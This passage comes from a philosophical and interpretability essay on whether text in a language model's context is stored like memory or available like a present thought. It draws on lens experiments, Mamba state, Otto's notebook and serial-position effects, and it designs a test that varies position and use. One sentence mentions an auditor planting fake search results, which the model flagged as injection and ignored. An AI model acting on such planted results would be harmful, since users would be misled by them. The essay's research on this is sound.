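One reason to think the whole context is occurrent is that every head with full attention compares its query with the fuse-box sentence at each word of the letter, without a prior step that selects page twenty. Your street name, by contrast, plays no obvious part in most of what you think. On this view, the file is more like a page that stays in front of the reader than a remembered text. Dehaene and Naccache's remark about the model's sense of time fits this view.

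But comparing something is too little to count as thinking about it. Someone who goes through a card catalogue to find one book handles every card on the way, and we wouldn't say they are thinking about all the books. If an attention weight of one in 22,000 is enough, then all 100,000 tokens of a long file are occurrent at every step, and "occurrent" no longer distinguishes what the model is using from what it isn't. The test of replacing "blue" with "green" does distinguish them, and by that test the model isn't using the fuse-box sentence while it writes about the deposit.

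The list experiment is also evidence against the occurrent view. If every word stayed active after the model had read it, it would be odd for only six to show up in the J-space. A defender of that view could reply that the other 74 are active in the part of the vector that the lens doesn't read. That is possible, since the line length was active there. But the line length affected where the line broke, whereas nobody has shown that the 74 words affected anything.

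### Stored until a cue arrives

The cached keys and values fit the definition of a disposition quite closely. They don't change while the model writes the letter, and they have a large effect when a query matches them.

In the clearest demonstration, Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for a concept such as "lightning" to the residual stream while the model was reading a user's message. In the message, the user said that someone might have implanted a thought and asked the model to report it. In most trials, the model named the concept when it reached that point in its reply, and not before. The concept was available from the time the model read the message, but it affected the output only when the model needed it to answer.

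The experiment also shows how the concept reached the answer. The researchers identified the 1 per cent of attention heads in the workspace layers that copy J-space contents most strongly and faithfully from one position to another. Switching these heads off cut the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random heads did not lower it. However, the researchers supplied the start of a reply in which the model claims to have noticed a thought, so the experiment tests whether the model can retrieve the concept, not whether it would have noticed it unprompted.

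There is a human parallel in theories of activity-silent working memory. An older picture of short-term memory has neurons firing for as long as a person keeps a phone number in mind. On the activity-silent account, the firing can stop. Temporary changes in the strength of the connections between neurons keep the number, and a cue brings the activity back. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with attention over earlier tokens and mention a mathematical link between the two. We can see the link by dropping the exponential from the attention formula and using the raw product of query q and key k_j as the weight:

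Σ_j (q · k_j) v_j = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q

The sum in brackets is a single matrix. Each token adds its own term to it, much as an experience might alter a set of connections, and nothing further happens until a query arrives. With keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 5 and 7, the matrix is the row (5, 7). The query (1, 0) retrieves 5, and (0, 1) retrieves 7. If the keys overlap, a query for one item also retrieves some of the other. Ordinary attention avoids this by storing every key and value separately, which is why Gurnee and colleagues expect language models to use this kind of storage far more reliably than people do.

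The term "dispositional" also fits knowledge in the weights, such as the capital of France, so it doesn't capture what is special about the context, which the model can often repeat word for word. The cached sentence can still count as a disposition, but this is a reason to divide dispositions further, as psychologists divide memory.

### A gap between violin and river

A preliminary result suggests that the context may not simply be a store that needs no upkeep. Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting trace conditioning, a test from research on learning in animals and people. If a tone overlaps with a puff of air to the eye, people can learn to blink at the tone without being aware of the connection, but if a second or two of silence separates the two, they learn only if they are aware of it. The usual explanation in workspace theory is that something has to keep the tone active across the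 gap.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic proposed the version for Claude, which uses lists whose first word determines the last. For example, whenever "violin" comes first, "river" comes last, with a varying number of irrelevant words in between. Removing the J-space made the model worse at supplying the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent. Dehaene and Naccache give no figures or gap lengths and call the result preliminary.

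The last position in a transformer can attend directly to the first word, so the J-space need not keep "violin" active until the end, even though the result looks like human trace conditioning. The list experiment also makes it doubtful that "violin" would stay in the J-space past half a dozen unrelated words, unless the model had learned that this word mattered. The J-space may instead be needed at the end, to work out that the first word is the one to look for. Or the longer lists may be harder, since removing the J-space hurts performance more on most hard tasks than on easy ones.

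An experimenter could tell these possibilities apart by removing the J-space only at the irrelevant words. If performance still falls, the model was keeping "violin" active in the J-space across those words, like a present thought. If performance falls only when the J-space is also removed at the final position, the J-space is involved in recalling the word, which was stored like a memory.

### Where Mamba keeps the past

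A transformer's store of separate keys and values is a design choice. Mamba, a family of language models, has no attention and no key-value cache. Each of its layers has a recurrent state of fixed size, which it updates at every token:

new state = A × old state + B × current input

A determines how much of the old state is kept and B how much of the new token is added, and both can depend on the text. By the time the model reaches the question, all the information it has about page twenty has to be in this state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, fitted one Jacobian lens to the residual stream of several Mamba models and another to the recurrent state.

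One of their prompts was "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". Both lenses showed "Seattle", which isn't in the prompt, at the end of "Needle". While Mamba-2 processed "its northern border", Seattle fell out of the top 100 in the residual stream at every layer they examined, but it stayed in first place throughout in the state of one middle layer. At the last token, Seattle ranked first again in the residual stream, and the model answered correctly.

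This is very like a memory that drops out of mind and returns when needed, but it doesn't always happen. When the model had to work out the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" never reached the state lens's top 100. It became visible in the residual stream near the end, and the answer was again correct. Wang and Reid chose these examples for illustration, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

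Word lists give broader evidence. Near the end of 80-word lists, an average of 7.5 earlier words appeared among the state lens's top five predictions at some layer in Mamba-1, and 6.7 in Mamba-2. In the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer of similar size, the average was 2.1. The Pythia count leaves out the key-value cache, where a transformer keeps the list, so the difference doesn't mean that Mamba remembers more.

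The evidence that Mamba uses what the state lens shows is much weaker. When Wang and Reid made the kind of swap that changed spider to ant, Mamba-2 gave the new answer to two-step questions in only 7 of 90 trials. A stronger edit put the new concept among the five most likely outputs in 333 of 335 naming trials. But on two-step questions, it often made the models output the new concept itself instead of the answer that follows from it. These models have at most 2.8 billion parameters and often couldn't answer the original questions, so the failures may be weak evidence about recurrent state in general.

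In Mamba, content can be continuously maintained without being in use, a distinction that the comparison with human memory tends to obscure. Every new token rewrites the model's state, so Seattle survives only if each update preserves it. In that respect it resembles a thought that someone keeps in mind. Yet it can be absent for several tokens from the residual stream, where the model processes the current word.

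### Strong enough but unattended

The brain also maintains information that a person isn't using, and workspace theorists call one form of it preconscious. In *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006) divided unconscious perception into subliminal and preconscious. A subliminal stimulus is too weak to reach the workspace even if the person attends to it, while a preconscious stimulus is strong enough but doesn't reach it because the person's attention is elsewhere.

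People who are busy with one target often miss a word that follows it closely. For about the first 180 milliseconds, their visual areas responded to a missed word essentially as they did to a word they saw, so a weak signal did not explain the miss. According to Dehaene and colleagues, loops of activity keep such a stimulus in a sensory buffer for a few hundred milliseconds. If the workspace becomes free in time, the person sees the stimulus. If another stimulus wipes the buffer first, the person never sees it. They therefore distinguish accessibility from access, and call a stimulus preconscious when it is accessible but not accessed.

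Neglected text looks roughly similar. In the cases where Hsieh and colleagues restored the right answer by correcting attention, the passage was encoded strongly enough to be used but was unattended. An encoding failure would correspond to a subliminal stimulus, since more attention wouldn't help. Unlike "dispositional", the term "preconscious" therefore distinguishes a fuse-box sentence that the model could have used from one that it stored badly.

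The likeness weakens when we compare what happens before access. A preconscious stimulus is intensely active but fades in under a second, and it is kept out of the workspace by something else already there. The cached vectors of the fuse-box sentence have no activity to fade, and can remain in the cache through 100,000 tokens. The model also builds its J-space afresh at each position, so whatever filled it during the letter doesn't have to be cleared before the fuse box can enter in response to the question.

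The line length in the earlier experiment is a better match. It was active in the model's current processing, guided a routine action, and entered the J-space as soon as the task required a report. If anything in a transformer is preconscious in the sense of Dehaene and colleagues, it is probably this kind of content in the residual stream rather than the text in the cache.

### If the J-space is only working memory

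Calling text "preconscious" also presupposes a workspace for it to enter. The blogger izaktait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, argues that the J-space isn't one. In a global workspace, processors compete for entry, and the winning content goes back to all of them for another round. Within a step, a transformer only passes information forward through its layers. Each layer also has its own J-space, so the J-space is not a single place. On this view, it does the job of working memory by keeping intermediate results such as "spider" stable from layer to layer until a later layer uses them.

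Gurnee and colleagues concede much of this. They found no clearly separate processors and no loops, and claim only that the J-space has several of a workspace's functions. But there is some evidence of competition. When they fed the model a blend of two country names, the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the vectors settled on one country or the other. The swap of France for China also changed answers about capitals, languages and continents. A store by itself doesn't explain this, because something has to make its contents usable by many processes.

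If the J-space is a workspace, the fuse-box sentence in the file is a candidate for entry. If it is working memory, the file outside it looks more like long-term memory. But izaktait's argument concerns how information lasts from one layer to the next within a single step. Between steps, the J-space holds very little, as the word lists showed, and the cache stores the information. Human working memory both keeps a phone number for several seconds and operates on it, while a transformer seems to divide these functions between the cache and the J-space.

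### A notebook that other people write in

Some stored beliefs may be outside the head. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, as Inga did before she recalled it, because his notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her. He always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds there. Clark and Chalmers also consider whether the information counts as a belief only if he accepted it when he wrote it down.

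A context window is like Otto's notebook in that it holds the words verbatim, and they are lost if someone throws them away. In practice it is even more accessible than the notebook, since a model uses it at every step. But some parts of it may be harder to use than others. If Otto reliably found what he wanted on the first and last pages but often missed it in the middle, we would hesitate to say he believed what was written on the middle pages.

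The larger difference is that a model doesn't trust everything in its context, most of which other people write. In one test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results about Anthropic. As the model read them, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", and the model ignored the results in its reply. The results were stored as well as any other text, but the model didn't believe them the way Otto believed the address. "Stored memory" should therefore mean a stored record here, which the model may or may not believe.

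Text that a model writes for itself is closer to Otto's case. Removing the J-space reduced the model's performance on school maths much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

### The same sentence read, stored and recalled

On the remaining view, the fuse-box sentence has no single status, because a model attends to it at some steps and not at others. The best support comes from experiments in which only the question changes. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, found the same effect with images when they adapted the Jacobian lens to models that take both pictures and text. The concepts the lens showed just before the answer depended on whether the question was about an object or, say, its colour. In a model they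 followed through training, concepts became readable early, but the model learned to select the relevant ones reliably only later. Holding information and bringing it up on request thus seem to be partly separate abilities.

It is hard to say how much attention is enough, and from which heads. A large model has thousands of heads, and at any step some may attend to the fuse-box sentence while others don't. Attention weights have no natural threshold, and attention sinks show that a head can give most of its weight to a token and take almost nothing from it. Presence in the J-space isn't a reliable criterion either. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the task was to name the language or just to continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the text in Spanish. Bogdan and Lindsey's copied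 traits were likewise usable for one question but not for another. So whether a content is like a present thought or a stored memory has to depend on whether the current process uses it, and attention only makes that use possible.

The table follows the fuse-box sentence through the agent's conversation. "Accessed" means that it has entered the workspace in the functional sense.

| View | Model reads the sentence | Model writes the letter | Model answers the question |
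|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrent | Occurrent | Occurrent, with almost no effect | Occurrent, with a large effect |
| Dispositional | Occurrent | Dispositional | Occurrent again |
| Preconscious | Accessed, or preconscious if it doesn't enter the workspace | Preconscious | Accessed |
| Varies with attention | Occurrent | Stored, apart from any step that uses it | Occurrent |

The views differ most over the letter, where the dispositional view seems to fit a transformer best. The cached vectors don't change, they have no noticeable effect on the letter, and a cue can bring their content into use. The view that status varies with attention agrees about this case, and adds that status can change from one word to the next. If the letter mentioned the electricity supply, the sentence about the fuse box might become active for a few tokens and then become inactive again.

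Recall also leaves the vectors on page twenty unchanged. Attention uses them to assemble new content in the residual stream at the end of the conversation, and it is this new content that becomes active. When a person remembers something, we tend to say that the memory itself has become conscious. In a transformer, the record and the thought are at different positions, so the sentence can be stored on page twenty and occurrent in the answer at the same time.

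## Does position-dependent use show that the context is not globally available?

When a model misses the fuse-box sentence on page twenty but finds it on page forty, it is natural to conclude that page twenty isn't globally available to the model. Written out in full, the argument has a step that is easy to skip:

1. A content is globally available to a system only if every consumer process in the system can use it.
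2. In some language models, some content in the context goes unused because of where it stands, although the task calls for it.
3. A process that leaves a content unused for this reason can't use that content.
4. So in those models, not everything in the context is globally available.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it is modest. One sentence that one process can't use is enough to make it true, even if the model can fully use the other thirty-nine pages. But each premise holds only in a narrower form than the one given here, and the weakest step is the inference from "doesn't use" to "can't use".

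### Every process, or enough of them

Dehaene and Naccache describe information as being broadcast "so that any processor can read it and act on it". No mind could do this if "any" is taken literally. The reflex that narrows your pupils in bright light can't use the fact that your sister has moved to Leeds, and the first layer of a transformer can't use anything that a later layer computes.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) make a similar point in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, with a thought experiment about a conscious system whose workspace exchanges information with every module. It would be odd if adding one module that sends information to the workspace but gets nothing back made the system unconscious. They therefore require only that the workspace broadcast to "sufficiently many" modules, but don't say how many that is.

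Under this weaker requirement, a sentence can be globally available even if one process can't use it. Most experiments on position have tested only short verbal answers, so it matters whether the same failure would affect other processes. It probably would if attention never brought the sentence to the end of the prompt, because inference and action would start from the same vectors as the answer. The errors that Hsieh and colleagues repaired by correcting attention were of this kind. But the heads that copy text word for word may not be the heads that retrieve it by meaning, so a model that fails to quote a sentence might still reason from it.

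The premise is defensible if "every consumer process" covers only reasoning, the control of action, and speech, which are the uses Block includes in his definition of access. If a model couldn't use page twenty for one of these, its whole context would not be available in the usual sense.

### Which models the argument covers

The general claim that language models neglect the middle of their context is false. Among newer models, GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100 per cent on MRCR even at the longest inputs, and Claude-1.3 was already nearly perfect in 2023 at finding random identifiers anywhere in a list. The premise therefore has to name a model, a task and a length, as in "GPT-3.5-Turbo answered less often from the tenth of twenty passages than from the first". That claim is well supported, but nobody has published a comparable finding for Astra.

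A model's attention can reach every position in the context without the model using every position equally well. Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters could attend to every earlier token in every layer, but before instruction tuning its accuracy differed by 20 points between its best and worst positions. One such model is enough to refute the inference that everything in the context must be available because attention can reach it. Later models have done better, but the inference still fails. If a newer transformer with the same reach uses all positions equally well, something besides reach must explain it, most likely training.

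Results from 2023 are irrelevant to the claim that everything in Astra's context is available to Astra. Astra's average score was near 100 per cent in the task that OpenAI tested, so neglect can have lowered it only slightly.

### A disposition that sometimes fails

One objection is that a model's failure to use a sentence doesn't show that the content was unavailable. In Block's definition, "poised" describes what a state is ready to do, and a model may sometimes fail to use a sentence it was ready to use, just as a person who is ready to catch a ball sometimes drops it.

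This is right about a single miss, but experiments on position report success rates. In "Lost in the Middle", the worst score with 300 pairs of random identifiers was 45.6 per cent without the key at the start of the prompt, where guessing would score zero. The model may have had roughly a 46 per cent chance of finding any given pair at that position, or it may have always been able to find 46 per cent of the pairs and never the rest.

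An experimenter could tell them apart by asking for each of 100 pairs ten times, with the other pairs in a new order each time. If every attempt has an independent 46 per cent chance of success, the chance of missing the same pair ten times is

0.54¹⁰ ≈ 0.002

so the model would probably find every pair at least once. If some pairs are beyond its reach at that place, it would miss about 54 of them every time. In the first case, all the pairs are available but the model uses them unreliably. In the second, most of them are unavailable there, at least for this kind of question. The published average is the same either way.

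The word "poised" doesn't imply a figure for how reliable a disposition must be before the content counts as available, and any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. We would say that a person lacks access to a colleague's name if it escapes her nineteen times in twenty, but not if it escapes her one time in twenty.

For many purposes no cut-off is necessary. Block allows degrees of access, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini define a state as access-conscious "to the extent that" it is available for reasoning, speech and action. If availability comes in degrees and the rate of use measures it, page twenty is less available to a model that uses it less often than page forty. This conclusion doesn't require inferring "unusable" from "unused", and it contradicts the claim that all past tokens are equally available, if that claim is about use and not only about attention. But it doesn't show that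 any page is unavailable. Claude-1.3's accuracy on twenty passages varied by about four points across positions, and it would be strange to conclude from this that it lacked access to the fifth passage.

Whether a model "can use" information also depends on how much help we allow. A model's accuracy on random identifiers rose to nearly 100 per cent when the experimenters gave it the key before the list as well as after. Hsieh and colleagues recovered some answers by correcting attention, but information that reaches the answer only after an engineer adjusts the network isn't "ready and waiting", just as a memory isn't if only a surgeon's electrode could bring it back. Repeating the question before the text is a more ordinary kind of help, though the user has to give it.

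A model can write out its reasoning without outside help. Opus 4.6 found the alphabetical run in 25 of 100 lists without reasoning effort and in 97 with high effort. Whether the run was available in the other 72 is ambiguous, because it was available to the model over a long reply but not for an immediate answer. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026), a preprint that turns workspace theory into six markers, deals with this kind of ambiguity by fixing the boundary of the system before rating anything. The same precaution would help here, because "the model" may mean one pass through the layers, a whole reply, or a product with search tools.

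### People forget the middle too

In 1962, the psychologist Bennet Murdock had people listen to lists of words and write down as many as they could, in any order. They did best with the last few words, fairly well with the first few, and worst with those in between. Nobody concludes from this that people lack access to what they hear. The objection is that it is unfair to conclude this about language models from a similar pattern.

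But the comparison conflates a person's general capacity for access with her access to a particular word. The participants plainly had the capacity, and they probably had access to each word as they heard it. Someone who can't produce the eleventh word a minute later doesn't have access to it at that moment, and we would normally say so. She may recall it with a hint, so we hesitate to say that she has lost it. The argument about models also draws a conclusion about particular contents, so the human curve doesn't count against it. Nobody claims that everything a person has heard remains available to her, but people do claim that everything in a model's context remains available to it.

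The objection does succeed against the stronger conclusion that a model has no global workspace because it neglects the middle of its input. Murdock's participants are a counterexample to that inference, since their recall is uneven but they have the capacities that workspace theory is meant to explain.

List recall is also a poor comparison because the letting agent's file is still there when the model answers, whereas a list that people have heard is gone. A closer human case would be someone with the forty pages on her desk who may look things up. Given enough time, she should find the fuse box whichever page it is on, and if she gave up after checking both ends of the file, we would blame her search. This comparison makes a model's neglect look worse than forgetting. But it also favors the human, who can turn the pages one at a time, while a model that must answer at once can look only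 as many times as it has layers.

Viewers who miss the person in the gorilla suit also have the content in front of them, but workspace theorists deny that they have access to it at that moment. This human evidence supports the argument if text in the context is more like something in view than like a stored memory. Otherwise, list recall is the closer comparison, though an imperfect one because the full text stays in the model's context.

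### When a model passes the needle test

Conversely, success at retrieval does not establish global availability. A perfect score on a needle test at every position shows that one consumer process, cued report, can reach content anywhere in the context, but not whether inference and action can reach it too. Gurnee and colleagues begin their paper with the thoughts that people can put into words, deliberately hold in mind, and use in working on a problem, and a needle test covers only the first of these abilities.

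In people, a content can affect some behaviors without affecting others. Dehaene and Naccache give the example of visual illusions that affect what people see and say without necessarily affecting how they move. A researcher who measured only their movements would reach a different conclusion about what information they had than one who measured only their reports.

Dehaene and Naccache also describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude's ability to name or avoid an implied concept. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to either name the country or give a different one. When the researchers deleted the lens direction for the implied concept in the early layers of the workspace, the model could still name the concept nearly as well as before, but it failed to avoid it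 about five times as often. When they deleted the direction in the late layers instead, the model became less likely to produce the concept under either instruction.

After the early deletion, a test of naming alone would have shown almost nothing wrong. But the model could no longer use the content in a task that required it to keep track of the concept while saying something else. Because the researchers damaged the model to get this result, it shows that the two uses can depend on different representations, but not how often content is available for one use but not the other in ordinary operation. In an undamaged model, however, Bogdan and Lindsey found copied traits that the model used to answer some questions but not others.

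A similar gap may exist for text deep in a long context, since GPT-5.4's success on MRCR didn't carry over to finding alphabetical runs. We can't attribute this difference to the processes alone, because the targets and the amount of searching also differed. No published experiment seems to hold the fact and its position fixed while changing only how the model must use the fact.

### What workspace assessments count

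Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare three proposals for what a machine would need to have a global workspace, which differ on how widely the workspace's contents must be available. VanRullen and Kanai (2021) required immediate broadcast to every other module. Juliani and colleagues (2022) required only that the workspace interact with a set of modules that can change over time. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) required specialised systems that can work in parallel, a workspace of limited capacity whose contents are available to all of those systems, and attention that depends on the system's current state.

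*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* counts a shared state as globally available if several processes can write to it, several can read from it, and it supports at least two distinct functions, such as planning and reporting. To test this, a researcher would disrupt the shared state and see whether more than one function gets worse. A variable that feeds a single function doesn't count, and neither does a "workspace" that only generates the model's explanations of itself.

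The same results can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a model can say where the fuse box is and draw inferences from that information, but never uses it when choosing an action. The information supports two functions, so it meets the preprint's minimum for that part of the marker. It fails the standard that requires every module to be able to use it. Under Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's standard, the answer depends on how many modules are enough. If the model could only quote the sentence, the information would not be globally available under any of the three standards, however reliably the model quoted it.

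The preprint applies its markers to GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models without their tools and rates global availability as "Partial", with low confidence. It infers this from the standard transformer design, without measuring any particular model. It appeared in January 2026, before Gurnee and colleagues published their findings on the J-space. Its candidate for the workspace is the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) had likewise noted that attention heads write information into parts of the residual stream that all later layers can read, but only within one pass through the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the case for the residual stream as a workspace weak, because the stream isn't a clear bottleneck and doesn't send its contents back to earlier modules. It adds that the J-space does seem to act as a bottleneck.

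The J-space evidence hasn't settled the matter. In a commentary published alongside Dehaene and Naccache's, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues call it the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from this kind of research, but they remain uncertain about parts of the case for a workspace. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) think there is good support for a privileged set of representations but much less for a full global workspace.

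All these assessments concern the vectors that the model is working with at a given step, and hardly concern the forty pages of context behind them. Positional neglect shows that some content has trouble getting into those vectors, but it doesn't show how widely content is broadcast once it is there. Workspace theory even predicts that most content will be outside the workspace at any moment.

In one design that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose, a language agent (a program built around a language model) stores its perceptions, beliefs, desires and plans as text. At regular intervals, a competition function picks up to 50 items that may enter the workspace. It might reserve ten places for the most salient perceptions and fill the other forty by ranking beliefs, desires and plans on importance, relevance and recency. An old belief can therefore lose its place to a newer one simply because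 it is old. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent would be conscious if global workspace theory is correct, so by their standard a system can have a workspace and still have a built-in preference for recent content. Under the six-marker preprint's criteria, however, a system gets no credit for selection if the most recent item always wins.

Neglect would matter much more for the kind of system Chalmers describes. He suggests that people may need a selective workspace only because their brains would otherwise be overloaded. A machine with more capacity might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems at once, and could arguably be conscious of much more than we are. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar suggestion about a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand. Someone who thinks a language model is such a system, and that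 its context is the information it has available, would be wrong about any page the model can't use.

The reach of attention doesn't by itself show that a transformer works this way. Chandaria and colleagues point out that self-attention gives a "superficial appearance of integration", because each token can attend to others but the parts of the system don't constrain one another in return. They also see no genuine competition for a limited resource in attention. That goes a little far, since softmax makes positions compete for weight, although it doesn't force the model to choose a few items and exclude the rest.

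No experiment on position can by itself determine whether a content is available enough for access consciousness if it can be used in only some of these ways, or only from some positions.

### Ten places and four uses

A better test would cross position with use. An experimenter puts one fact at ten evenly spaced places in the handover file and, at each place, tries four tasks that need it. The file is otherwise the same, and the task always comes last. For the fuse-box sentence, the tasks might look like this:

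| Use | Request after the file | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Cued report | Say where the fuse box is. | The model names the blue cupboard. |
| Inference | The power has gone off. Say which piece of furniture the tenant must move. | The model names the blue cupboard. |
| Choice of action | An electrician is coming to replace the fuse box. Use the booking tool to have one item moved first. | The model books the blue cupboard. |
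| Unprompted notice | Correct the spelling in a letter to the tenant, which puts the fuse box in the porch. | The model points out the conflict with the file. |

The inventory should list a dozen other pieces of furniture, so that a guess is rarely right. The experimenter would also need many files with different facts, because one sentence might be unusually easy to find.

The four tasks aren't equally hard, so raw accuracy would mix availability with difficulty. Running each task without the target, and again with the target alone, corrects for this. For each place and use,

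usable share = (success with target in place − success without target) / (success with target alone − success without target)

A value of 1 means that the model uses the target sentence as well as it does when given that sentence alone, and 0 means that it does no better than without the sentence. If a model makes the inference in 20 per cent of runs without the target, 90 per cent with the target alone and 55 per cent with the target on page twenty, its usable share on that page is (55 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 0.5.

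The numbers in the next table are invented to show what different kinds of availability would look like. Each cell gives numbers for three of the ten positions, in the order start, middle, end.

| Pattern (invented numbers) | Cued report | Inference | Choice of action | Unprompted notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.98, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.97, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.95, 0.96, 0.95 |
| Position-bound | 0.95, 0.52, 0.96 | 0.94, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.93, 0.51, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.49, 0.94 |
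| Process-bound | 0.98, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.41, 0.40, 0.42 | 0.12, 0.11, 0.13 |
| Bound by both | 0.98, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95, 0.88, 0.96 | 0.90, 0.66, 0.93 | 0.71, 0.20, 0.78 |

A needle test would fill in only the column for cued report, so it would identify the position-bound model but couldn't distinguish the other three. The pattern in the last row is worth looking for in current models, because a model can have perfect retrieval scores and still overlook a contradiction on page twenty when nobody tells it to check.

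In the position-bound row, all four uses drop by about the same amount in the middle, which suggests a fault in something they share, such as the step that brings the sentence to the end of the prompt. In the process-bound row, position makes no difference, and the model fails because of how it has to use the fact. The argument from neglect applies to the position-bound model and to the one bound by both position and process. The process-bound model's context isn't globally available either, but an experiment that varied only position would not show this.

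Each use of the fact should be tested in a separate run, because once the model has written that the fuse box is behind the blue cupboard, the fact is also at the end of the context, and a later success may come from that copy. The same thing happens when a model writes out its reasoning, so the experimenter should run the test both with and without written reasoning. A model that does well only with written reasoning can use the fact on page twenty, but has to copy it forward first.

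Asking for a report and then an action in the same run would still help to test whether the two are connected. Chandaria and colleagues argue that a behavioural test of consciousness should look at a system's whole pattern of behaviour over time, and in particular at whether what it reports affects what it then does. If a model correctly says the fuse box is behind the blue cupboard but then books the removal of the wardrobe, its report is weak evidence that the content was available for action.

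With 200 files for each combination of place and use, the test would take 8,000 runs per model, plus the controls. If the true success rate were 80 per cent, two combinations would commonly differ by about four percentage points by chance. The test could therefore detect a dip like the one in the position-bound row, but not a dip of two or three points.

Unprompted notice is the hardest of the four to score. A model that objects to every letter would seem to do well, so some of the letters should agree with the file. A model may also detect the conflict but not report it because the user asked only about spelling. To test for this, the experimenter could follow up by asking the model to check the letter against the file, without mentioning the fuse box. If the model then finds the error wherever the target stands, page twenty was available for checking, but only once someone had asked for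 a check. On an open model, the Jacobian lens might also show whether words such as "wrong" or "conflict" were active inside the model while it was correcting the spelling.
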